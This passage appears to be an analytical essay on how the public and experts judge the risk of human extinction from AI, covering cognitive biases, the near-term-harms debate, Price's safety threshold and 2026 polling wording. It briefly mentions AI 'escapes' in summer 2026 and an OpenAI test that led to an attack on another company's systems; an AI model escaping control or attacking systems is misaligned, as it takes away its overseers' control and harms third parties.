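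People who distrust public judgment can give the same advice as people who trust it. Sunstein says that a government trying to raise concern about a genuine danger should describe the worst case instead of citing statistics, which is roughly what Soares recommends. Discussing a very small risk tends to make people more worried, even when most of what they hear is reassuring. When the economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting reports from government and industry, they put more weight on the alarming report, whichever side it came from. If the same is true of AI, a debate between a worried scientist and a calm one would tend to leave the audience more worried, regardless of who argued better.

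### Yudkowsky's two positions

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter lists many reasons to expect people to misjudge dangers like extinction, although he now campaigns on the assumption that ordinary people can grasp the danger from AI if somebody states it plainly. He writes in the chapter that people "do not become any smarter" because humanity's survival is at stake, and he suspects that they think less clearly. He says that people who would never hurt a child hear about extinction and remark that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive, but he admits that he has only noticed this in conversation.

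Much of the chapter is consistent with the later campaign. The errors it describes affect everyone, and many of its worst examples involve experts, so it gives no special reason to keep the argument from the public. Blunt wording might even remedy one of the problems he describes. He says phrases like "the end of the world" make people think of myths and films and forget that extinction would include the deaths of their own family and friends. "Everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" is less likely to bring a film to mind, but the chapter offers no evidence that the blunter phrase works better.

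It also describes an experiment that supports the case for speaking up. John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were waiting. When people were alone, 75% reported it. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of the real participants reported it. Each person looks to the others to judge whether there is an emergency, and sees people trying to look calm. Yudkowsky suggests that something similar keeps people from acting on extinction risks. Soares's hope that officials will speak once others do relies on the same idea.

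Other parts of the chapter are harder to reconcile with the campaign. Yudkowsky describes a lawyer who had invented his own theory of physics and defended it by saying that anyone who really understands physics can explain it to his grandmother. Yudkowsky asked whether he would advise a friend to argue his own case in court, and the lawyer fell silent. Following the explanation wouldn't enable the grandmother to check it, which makes it harder to argue that people need no technical training to judge the danger from AI.

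Adding a detail to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, since more things have to happen, but often makes it more convincing. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher probability to the same break happening together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The book's story of an AI that starts a plague has many such details. The story can illustrate the argument without being a forecast, but readers who think extinction is more likely because the story was vivid have made the same mistake as the forecasters.

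Yudkowsky's chapter is most critical of overconfidence. He suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without solid data or a tested model, the real odds are more like 20 to one. He includes his own forecasts in this criticism, since he had once given a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, and by 2008 that statement seemed to him "complete gibberish". The prediction in his book's title deserves the same suspicion.

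The two positions are compatible if the aim of plain speech is to get people to look at the problem and insist on caution, but not if the public's agreement is supposed to show that the argument is correct.

Yudkowsky also warns against using his list of biases to attack other people's views. He says any uncomfortable idea, even a true one, will look like a symptom of some bias. A skeptic can attribute fear of AI to dread, and a believer can attribute the skeptic's calm to availability bias, without either learning anything about AI.

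### Whether experts do better

Experts have some of these biases too, which weakens the case for leaving the matter to them. Yudkowsky describes a study that asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could go before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. In another study, doctors judged that a group of coughing patients had, on average, an 88% chance of pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of them had it.

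Experts also treat small risks as zero. Before the 1984 leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, chemical companies ignored the possibility of such an accident because they thought it so improbable, according to *High Stakes Decision Making*. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make a bomb.

Sunstein accepts that experts are often wrong, but thinks they do better than the public on the whole because they usually think about how many people a hazard is likely to kill, which forces them to consider its probability. That is a good argument about arsenic or air travel, where somebody has counted the deaths, but a much weaker one about extinction from AI, where no such count exists. Experts on AI know far more than the public about how the systems work, which should help them judge particular steps of the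 argument about extinction, but they don't have a record of correct predictions about it.

The public and specialists sometimes give similar answers. The typical American in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and specialists in extinction risk put it at 6% in a separate survey. This similarity doesn't prove that either group is right.

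Practice helps somewhat. In one experiment, people gave ranges for facts such as total American egg production and were supposed to be 98% sure that each range contained the true answer. The true answer was outside the range 34% of the time. After the researchers scored them and explained the problem at length, this fell to 19%, still far above the 2% that 98% confidence implies.

### Consent and fairness

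Slovic and others object that the public and the experts are often answering different questions. People care whether those exposed to a risk agreed to it, whether anyone can control it, and whether the people who benefit are also the ones in danger. A count of expected deaths leaves this out. On this view, ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that experts should learn from.

Sunstein accepts part of this, agreeing, for example, that government should take special care when a danger falls mainly on the poor. But he thinks most disagreements between experts and the public come from ignorance of the facts and probability neglect.

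The experiments support each side on different points. A concern for consent could easily explain why people fear nuclear waste more than an equal risk from radon, because somebody chose to put the waste there, and it may be reasonable to mind that. But it can't explain why people in the same research responded the same way to a waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to a risk of 1 in a million. Nor does fairness explain why people would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance.

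A poll showing strong opposition to AI may therefore reflect sound values, poor judgment of probability, or both. The view that a few companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives, whatever the odds, is a moral claim, and it would help if surveys included a separate question about it.

### From small gambles to the end of the world

Laboratory results from gambles with a $20 penalty may not carry over to the risk of extinction. *Exaggerated Risk* notes that choices between money gambles may not match choices about other kinds of risk. Several studies found that people become more cautious when researchers describe a gamble as a decision about insurance, even though the mathematics is identical. Because framing matters this much, a bias could be either stronger or weaker outside the laboratory.

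The claim that emotion makes people ignore probability also looks less secure when the emotion is real. Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants only imagined their shocks. *A shocking experiment* (2007) had people choose between lotteries with different chances of a shock, then gave them real shocks. They still paid attention to the odds, though they misjudged them in much the same way as people do with money.

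Experience can also correct how people judge risk. Sunstein expects people to consider probability more when they can see what a precaution would require them to give up. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were willing to spend less money and time waiting to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. A survey that mentions the medicines or income a country might lose by slowing AI could therefore get more careful answers than one that mentions only the danger. But frequent flyers learn what the queues are like and have many chances to change their minds, which nobody has with extinction.

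Some of the most striking failures involve probabilities that people rarely deal with, such as the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Many published estimates of the risk from AI lie between 1% and 25%. People use probabilities of that size whenever they decide whether to take an umbrella, so their trouble with tiny numbers may matter less for AI than for asteroids. The main reason for caution is the electric-shock experiment, in which people had trouble with 1% and 99%.

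## The view that nearer harms should come first

Even people who can weigh a 10% chance of extinction sensibly may not sign a petition about it. Many campaigners would rather talk about *near-term harms*, those AI does now or will do soon, such as lost jobs, fraud, wrongful arrests and damage to children who use chatbots. Some of them believe that AI could kill everyone but think that warning about it is a bad way to win public support. Others think the danger is speculative and that talking about it hurts the people AI is already harming. If warnings of extinction led millions to protest, those who object on strategic grounds should change their minds, but those who think the danger is speculative would be more worried.

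### A real danger but a poor campaign

Trippenbach and colleagues make the strategic case at length. They take extinction seriously and write partly for readers who already fear it. Their argument begins with *issue salience*, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important. Politicians have a reason to do what voters want when an issue ranks high; otherwise, lobbyists and officials mostly decide the outcome. Writing in November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues expected low salience to favor the AI industry, whose allies were setting up political funds to elect friendly legislators, much as the cryptocurrency industry had done.

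AI did rank low in a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. People can be worried about AI when a pollster asks but hardly think about it otherwise.

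By then, the risk of extinction from AI had been in the news for most of three years, but no mass movement had formed. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and a lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the contrast partly by the *self-reference effect*, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they can connect it with themselves. Most adults have a job or a child, but nobody has encountered a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that reminders of death put people off. In their own message test, messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst.

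Trippenbach and colleagues don't expect to mobilize everybody and would start with two groups that the survey suggests are unusually ready to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, fear for their white-collar jobs and join protests more often than most people. "World Guardians" are older and better off, vote and sign petitions, and worry about how AI will affect future generations. They estimate that the two groups contain about 51 million people across the five countries.

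However, people may not see a personal worry as a political issue. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The failure of three years of extinction warnings to start a mass movement is also weaker evidence for putting nearer harms first than it seems. Stories about biased algorithms, deepfakes and threatened jobs ran throughout the same period and didn't start one either. Trippenbach and colleagues can fairly reply that concern about jobs and deepfakes grew in some polls, while there was no strong sign of growing concern about extinction. But the comparison in the search data is between a boy's death and an open letter, and a death would probably get more attention whatever the subject.

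The public stayed quiet about extinction for a while longer. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, described people who had moved on and now used AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Six months later, Coxon resigned and extinction was widely covered in the news. That attention isn't the same as a movement, and the episode can be used to support both sides. It showed that extinction can capture the public's attention, but, as Axios pointed out, Americans were already souring on AI over nearer worries such as jobs and power bills.

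### From a lawsuit to a safety test

Trippenbach and colleagues still want rules that reduce the risk of extinction, but they expect the public to demand those rules for other reasons. They compare this to environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply grew into one lasting agenda.

Their main example is suicides linked to chatbots, which have outraged the public and made politicians want to act. The measures that would help include safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. None of these is specific to suicide, so once a government has inspectors with the right to examine a model, it can also ask them to look for worse dangers.

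Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the campaign could also stall at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators lasting powers. To prevent this, campaigners would have to present each victory as evidence that AI needs broader rules. The public would then have to follow the campaigners from smaller dangers to larger ones, and Soares doubts there is time for that. It is also discouraging that 80,000 artists ignored PauseAI.

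Even if the plan worked, the rules would cover only part of the risk. Audits and whistleblower protection would help most, because an inspector or employee can report dangers that no legislator thought of. Tests are narrower, since they mostly detect the dangers they were designed to detect. A model that never encourages self-harm might still help someone design a virus. Tests just before release may also come too late if a model can already do damage inside the company, as the escapes of summer 2026 suggest. Liability makes companies pay after a disaster, so it can't help if no one survives, but it could discourage the carelessness that leads to smaller accidents.

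Soares and ControlAI want a limit on how capable an AI system a company may build, and none of these measures sets one. A company could obey every rule and still build a superintelligence. The plan looks good to someone who thinks careful engineering can keep the risk low. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, the plan would do little to prevent extinction.

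Worry about jobs is even less closely linked to AI safety. The message about jobs did best in the message test, but that worry leads more naturally to retraining schemes and unemployment benefits, which don't make AI models safer.

### The people AI already harms

In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. They gave two main reasons, which appear in the AI Now Institute's extract from the editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to develop it, which attracts investment to AI companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that executives and technologists were dominating the debate while other communities were left out. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told them that the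 industry's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued for focusing on the people AI already harms rather than on predictions of human extinction. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They also described companies that lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the AI's output.

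Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, added a moral argument, quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and many others, and that acting only when a danger also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the earlier victims didn't matter. This is a strong objection to delaying action on present harms, but it doesn't show that the later danger is unreal, and extinction would also kill the people Whittaker wants to protect.

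The claim that extinction talk is a distraction needs more support. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warns that such talk could draw regulators, the public and researchers away from mass surveillance and disinformation. That would happen only if attention is limited and extinction talk takes it from those subjects in particular. Such talk might instead take attention from sport or tax policy, or make people more suspicious of AI in general, which would help campaigns against surveillance. Researchers have run some survey experiments to test this.

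Hanna and Bender also attack the science behind the warnings, saying that much of the industry's research is "junk science" that outsiders can't reproduce. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but nobody could check because the company wouldn't disclose the data. That was a fair complaint. Their description of language models as "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after a toy that gives stock answers to any question, has aged badly, because in 2026 one of OpenAI's tests led to an attack on another company's systems.

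Critics of extinction talk have mostly held their position. Wink's *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* (2026) summarizes Hanna and Bender's 2025 book *The AI Con* as arguing that optimists and doomsayers both exaggerate what AI will do. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Bender called AI companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". After Coxon's resignation, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that insiders who say their product could end humanity are really saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment.

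In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the researcher Timnit Gebru said that AI executives market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws.

These motives are a good reason to discount what executives say, but not to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to ban the product. A warning that is useful to a company can also be true. *Nature*'s editors were probably too confident that such warnings would weaken the case for regulation, since those of September 2026 worried even Ted Cruz. Some writers who distrust the companies just as much want to hold them to their warnings. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) advises readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t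 Exist* argues that AI's other catastrophic harms are reason enough to question the companies' power, whether or not extinction is likely.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the 2023 statement, gives one reason to doubt the executives' sincerity. It argues that company leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have shut down their data centers at once. This is a reasonable challenge, but the leaders could believe the danger is more distant, or expect that a less careful rival would carry on without them.

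### How little evidence is enough

The philosopher Huw Price thought that *Nature*'s editors had broken a basic rule of safety. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, states the rule this way: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price doesn't use a formula, but a simple version would be to examine a danger when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

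Here *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss that examining it in time would prevent, and *c* is the cost of examining it. If a disaster would kill 8 billion people and examining it costs as much as saving 800 lives by other means, the threshold for *p* is 800 divided by 8 billion, or one in 10 million.

Hospitals follow the same rule when they test many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing one heart attack is worse than raising several false alarms. Criminal courts, by contrast, put the burden of proof on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price thinks that for extinction, the burden should fall on anyone who wants to set the danger aside.

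Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, the launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers gave the physicist Richard Feynman estimates of about 1 in 100.

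This argument succeeds against the editorial. *Nature*'s editors called the warnings "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, which is a claim about motives and doesn't address the probability of extinction. Price points out that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to be as sure as the stakes required. Price doesn't claim that extinction is likely, and wants researchers and regulators to deal with present and future harms together, partly because early decisions about a technology can limit later ones.

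Price's argument is less convincing when it turns from examining a risk to accepting it. Price suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But an airline's risk is measured per flight, and it isn't clear whether the limit for AI should apply to each model, each year or all of history. Nobody could show that a new technology is that safe, either. Yudkowsky's warning about experts who say "a million to one" without solid data also applies to reassurances. If a technology had to meet this limit before going ahead, the rule could block almost any invention for which somebody can imagine a fatal accident.

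Examining a danger is usually much less burdensome than forbidding its source. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, a few people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists examined the possibility, found that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm, and then switched the machine on. No such natural experiment exists for AI, so an examination may end without a clear answer, and Price's rule doesn't cover that case.

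Price considers the objection that the rule would forbid almost everything, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. In one version, a mugger without a weapon promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. However unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes paying look worthwhile. Price answers that people should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

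This answer depends on whether the experts' estimates can be trusted, which is the point in dispute. If they are roughly right, extinction deserves attention under any sensible rule, even one without an especially low bar. If they rest on junk science, as Hanna and Bender argue, the case for attention depends entirely on the low bar and is again open to the Pascal's mugging objection. Kak also questioned the reliance on experts, complaining that the industry was deciding who counts as one.

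The rule also applies to catastrophes that Price's opponents fear. *Nature*'s editors warned that an arms race in AI weapons could lead to a catastrophic war, and someone else might fear that slowing AI would leave humanity without a defense against a deadly pandemic. Both dangers would qualify if the threshold were low enough. Price's rule can put all these dangers on the agenda, but it can't determine which should come first or how much time to take from people who need help now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent risks while making sure they understand the existential one. Price could accept that division of effort, but Soares could not, because he thinks there may be little time left.

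## What people mean when they tell a pollster that AI may end humanity

Polls in 2026 seemed to show that most Americans believe AI may kill everyone, but the share who appeared to fear extinction ranged from about a quarter to almost three-quarters. Much of that variation probably came from how pollsters asked the question. If most people already believe AI may kill everyone, campaigners can spend less time explaining the danger and more time getting people to act on it.

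### The polls of September 2026

From September 13 to 15, 2026, within a week of Coxon's post, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. It asked them how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These three groups add up to the 63% in Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

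About two-fifths of that 63% chose "moderate", a word that one person might use for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance. The rest, who made up 37% of Americans, saw a significant risk or something close to certainty. They are a large minority.

The highest figure came two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% had little or no concern. The wording makes it easy to express concern, because "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each weaken the claim. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sensibly be very concerned about it, just as a parent can be very concerned about a 1% chance that a child's fever is meningitis.

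Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it on their own. 52% said humans and 33% said AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore be thinking of a terrorist or a dictator with a powerful tool, while Yudkowsky, Soares and Hinton mostly warn about machines that nobody controls. Either could cause extinction, but a ban on superintelligence is a more obvious answer to uncontrolled machines than to human misuse.

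CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This worry is closer to what Hinton fears, but it also covers harms far less severe than extinction, such as a model emptying thousands of bank accounts.

Politico's poll also tested whether people see the warnings as a sales pitch. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, and 26% thought they say it to make their products seem more powerful. So most people who doubt that AI will end humanity may think the executives are wrong rather than lying.

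### Before the warnings and after

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", so its polls can be compared to see whether people became more afraid. In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46% (YouGov, 2023). That November, the total was 43% of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 with much the same wording, and YouGov found 43% again in June 2025.

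AI improved enormously during the first two years of public warnings, but concern about extinction fell a little and then rose again to a level no higher than where it began.

A flat average can hide opposite shifts in opinion, or a shift in only one group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

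If new evidence about AI had caused the rise, conservatives' views would probably have changed at least a little. They didn't, which suggests that politics played a part. President Trump has dismissed the warnings and treats AI as an economic priority, so worrying about AI may have become a way for liberals to oppose him. But liberals and conservatives also get different news, and a liberal who read more about the escapes of summer 2026 could have responded to evidence that a conservative never saw.

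Other surveys show less partisan division. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychology studies, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. That measure combined many worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, so it could have hidden a split over extinction. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Conservatives haven't become more worried in YouGov's series, but many were already worried when it began.

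YouGov's comparison covers more than three years, so it can't show how much of the change came after Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026. Older polls show that many people gave alarming answers well before then. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought people were at least somewhat likely to lose control of it.

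Yet when the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, only about a quarter said that extinction from AI was likely. The gap probably comes from differences in the two surveys' wording, answer options and samples, since it is hard to believe that half of the worried people calmed down over those eight months, in which AI got steadily better and more prominent. Politico's 63% can't be soundly compared with either earlier result. Comparing it with The Argument's figure would suggest that the September warnings had more than doubled the number of frightened Americans, while comparing it with Yahoo's 53% would suggest a modest rise over a year.

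A more general Quinnipiac question allows a fairer comparison between March and September 2026. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. The escapes, the resignation and the calls for a slowdown all came between the two polls. People could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life, but the result is evidence against the idea that Americans' feelings about AI in general changed greatly in September. A pollster could have measured the effect of the warnings much better by asking the same extinction question in August and again in late September.

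### Without a list of answers

Pollsters can also find out what people believe without mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a series of surveys that use an *open-ended question*, which people answer in their own words. The Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make extinction risks better known, asks Americans to list three events, in order of probability, "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if their list includes AI, robots or computers, but "technology" is too vague to count.

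| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The question gives respondents no statement to agree with, so their answers can't just be agreement with the pollster. The rise also began long before September 2026. The share had more than tripled by December 2025, before the escapes and Coxon's post, so an availability cascade set off by the post can't explain all of the growth in awareness. The Observatory suspects that the latest jump came from improvements in AI, what it calls the "rogue AI summer", and the press coverage.

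The samples are small, at about 300 people. Even if those people were a random sample of Americans, the usual margin of error for the latest figure would be:

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.054

The margin of error for one survey of this size is about 5 points either way. The margin for the difference between two such surveys is larger, because both figures are uncertain. For the rise from 24% to 34% it is about 7 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15% in the year after April 2023, but not a rise from 7% to 34%.

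The Observatory also says the increase is speeding up. The last 10 points took less than a year and the previous 9 took 20 months, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two rates could be the same.

The participants weren't a random sample, either. They came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They probably spend more time online than most people and may read more about AI. This matters more for the level than for the trend, since the Observatory recruited people the same way each time. The trend would still mislead if the people on Prolific had changed, for instance because more of them had taken part in research on AI. The Observatory doesn't think the 34% means much alone, and notes that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously.

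Respondents who name AI also don't necessarily expect it to kill everyone. A person who thinks human extinction is almost impossible still has to list three causes, and may put AI third, after nuclear war and an asteroid. The series is a good measure of whether people connect AI with extinction at all. About two-thirds of the latest sample still didn't connect them readily enough to put AI in their top three.

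People also pick AI less often when they choose from a list of dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens surveyed in August 2025 could select up to three likely causes of extinction. The most common choices were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). In an earlier round of the same series, only about 17% chose robots or AI. A question about AI alone lets people express worry without comparing AI to other dangers.

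### Concern, likelihood and agreement

Pollsters ask about extinction in several ways, and the answers aren't interchangeable. A question about *concern* combines how likely people think an event is, how bad it would be, and how they feel about it. A question about *likelihood* is supposed to leave out feelings, but phrases such as "somewhat likely" have no fixed meaning. Asking for a percentage avoids that ambiguity, but many people aren't used to giving one.

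In 2023, YouGov asked about both concern and likelihood for nine possible causes of extinction. The two rankings differed somewhat. These are the shares who thought that some of the causes were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity:

| Cause | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% |
| World war | 67% |
| An act of God | 62% |
| AI | 44% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% |
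| An alien invasion | 25% |

The 44% for AI looks less impressive next to the 25% for aliens. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) considers infertility and alien invasion quite unlikely causes and concludes that the public has a mixture of more and less plausible fears. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, advises people on careers and takes extinction from AI very seriously. One in ten Americans was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. Some of them may have thought hard about each one, but others would probably call any catastrophe worrying if a pollster brought it up.

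A related habit is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. People do it out of politeness, because they assume the person asking has a reason, or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. It affects agree-or-disagree questions most. In June 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities showed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to 2,407 American adults, and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It also asked whether people supported the statement, and estimated that 58% did. The similar result doesn't rule out acquiescence, because "yes" was the favorable answer to both questions. A better check would be to show half the sample an opposite statement, such as "The risk of extinction from AI does not deserve to be a global priority," and see whether about 26% agreed with it.

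It also matters whether the question names AI. Early in 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were. The previous June, 43% had been concerned that AI would. The difference is small enough to be chance, but concern about "a technology" should be higher, because the term covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. One explanation, based on Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability, is that "a technology" brings nothing specific to mind, whereas "AI" does.

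### From words to percentages

Rethink Priorities also asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of Americans would say exactly zero.

The average is so high because a few large answers raise it. One person who answers 90% adds as much to it as ninety people who answer 1%. Some of those large answers may not be beliefs, since people often say "50%" when they mean they have no idea. Rethink Priorities therefore advises reporting the full distribution of answers.

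A few weeks earlier, the organization had asked a similar question with verbal answer options, and an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". Few people would describe a 15% chance of everyone dying that way. Part of the gap may come from the dates, because the earlier survey asked about the next 10 and 50 years and the later one about the period up to 2100, but the dates probably don't explain all of it. Someone who would naturally say "no, I don't think so" may, when asked for a number, consider 5% or 10% suitably low.

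The time limit in a question has a large effect on the answers, and sometimes a reasonable one. *The case for reducing existential risk* describes how the researcher Spencer Greenberg repeated an earlier survey about extinction from climate change. He got a similar result when the question had no time limit, but the median fell to 1% when he asked about the next 50 years. Some fall makes sense, because extinction at any time in the future is more likely than extinction within 50 years. Many polls on AI give no date, so they may be counting people who expect extinction in a thousand years.

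### One in fifty or one in thirty million

The most striking effect of wording comes from research by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict unlikely events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) introduced a report on a tournament in which experts on catastrophic risks and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who typically put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%.

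In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample got the question in a different form. They first saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. Then they filled in the X in "1 in X" for each catastrophe. The typical answer for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million.

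A 2% chance is the same as 1 in 50, so the first answer was higher by a factor of:

30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000

People from the same pool put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% in one answer and 1 in 30 million in another. In expected value, with 8 billion people alive, the first is as bad as the certain death of 160 million people, and the second as bad as the certain death of about 267. If the first answer is right, extinction from AI is among the most urgent problems in the world. At 1 in 30 million, it is about a hundred times less likely than one person's death by lightning, and a government could reasonably leave it to a few academics.

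The lower answer is not necessarily the real one, because the second survey both replaced percentages with odds and gave examples, several of them extremely unlikely. People who have just read about lightning and presidents may feel that a really improbable event needs an X in the millions. In the discussion under the announcement, one reader suggested separating the two effects by giving the same examples as percentages, and by giving odds with more everyday examples, such as the roll of a die. Until someone does this, we can't tell how much of the 600,000-fold difference came from the odds.

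Asking for a percentage pushes people in the other direction because it suggests an answer between 1 and 100. Someone who wants to say "tiny" will often write 1%, and hardly anyone volunteers 0.00001%. The underlying difficulty, according to Morris (2023) in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, is that people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero but treat one as much bigger than it is when asked to think about it. Asking about extinction may therefore create some of the belief that the poll measures.

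*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers misunderstand odds, taking 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A few of the people who wrote an enormous X in "1 in X" could have made that mistake and meant that the risk was enormous.

One thing did survive the change of format. These are the median estimates for extinction by 2100:

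| | From any cause | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, in odds | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |

In every row, the median for AI is between 38% and 50% of the median for all causes. A ratio of medians isn't quite the share of the risk that a typical person attributes to AI, but these ratios suggest that people have a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other threats even when they have almost no idea what number to put on the risk. In Kunreuther and colleagues' experiment with chemical plants, people could likewise judge small risks only when they had something to compare them with. Morris proposes using such comparisons in surveys, by asking whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than, say, being struck by lightning.

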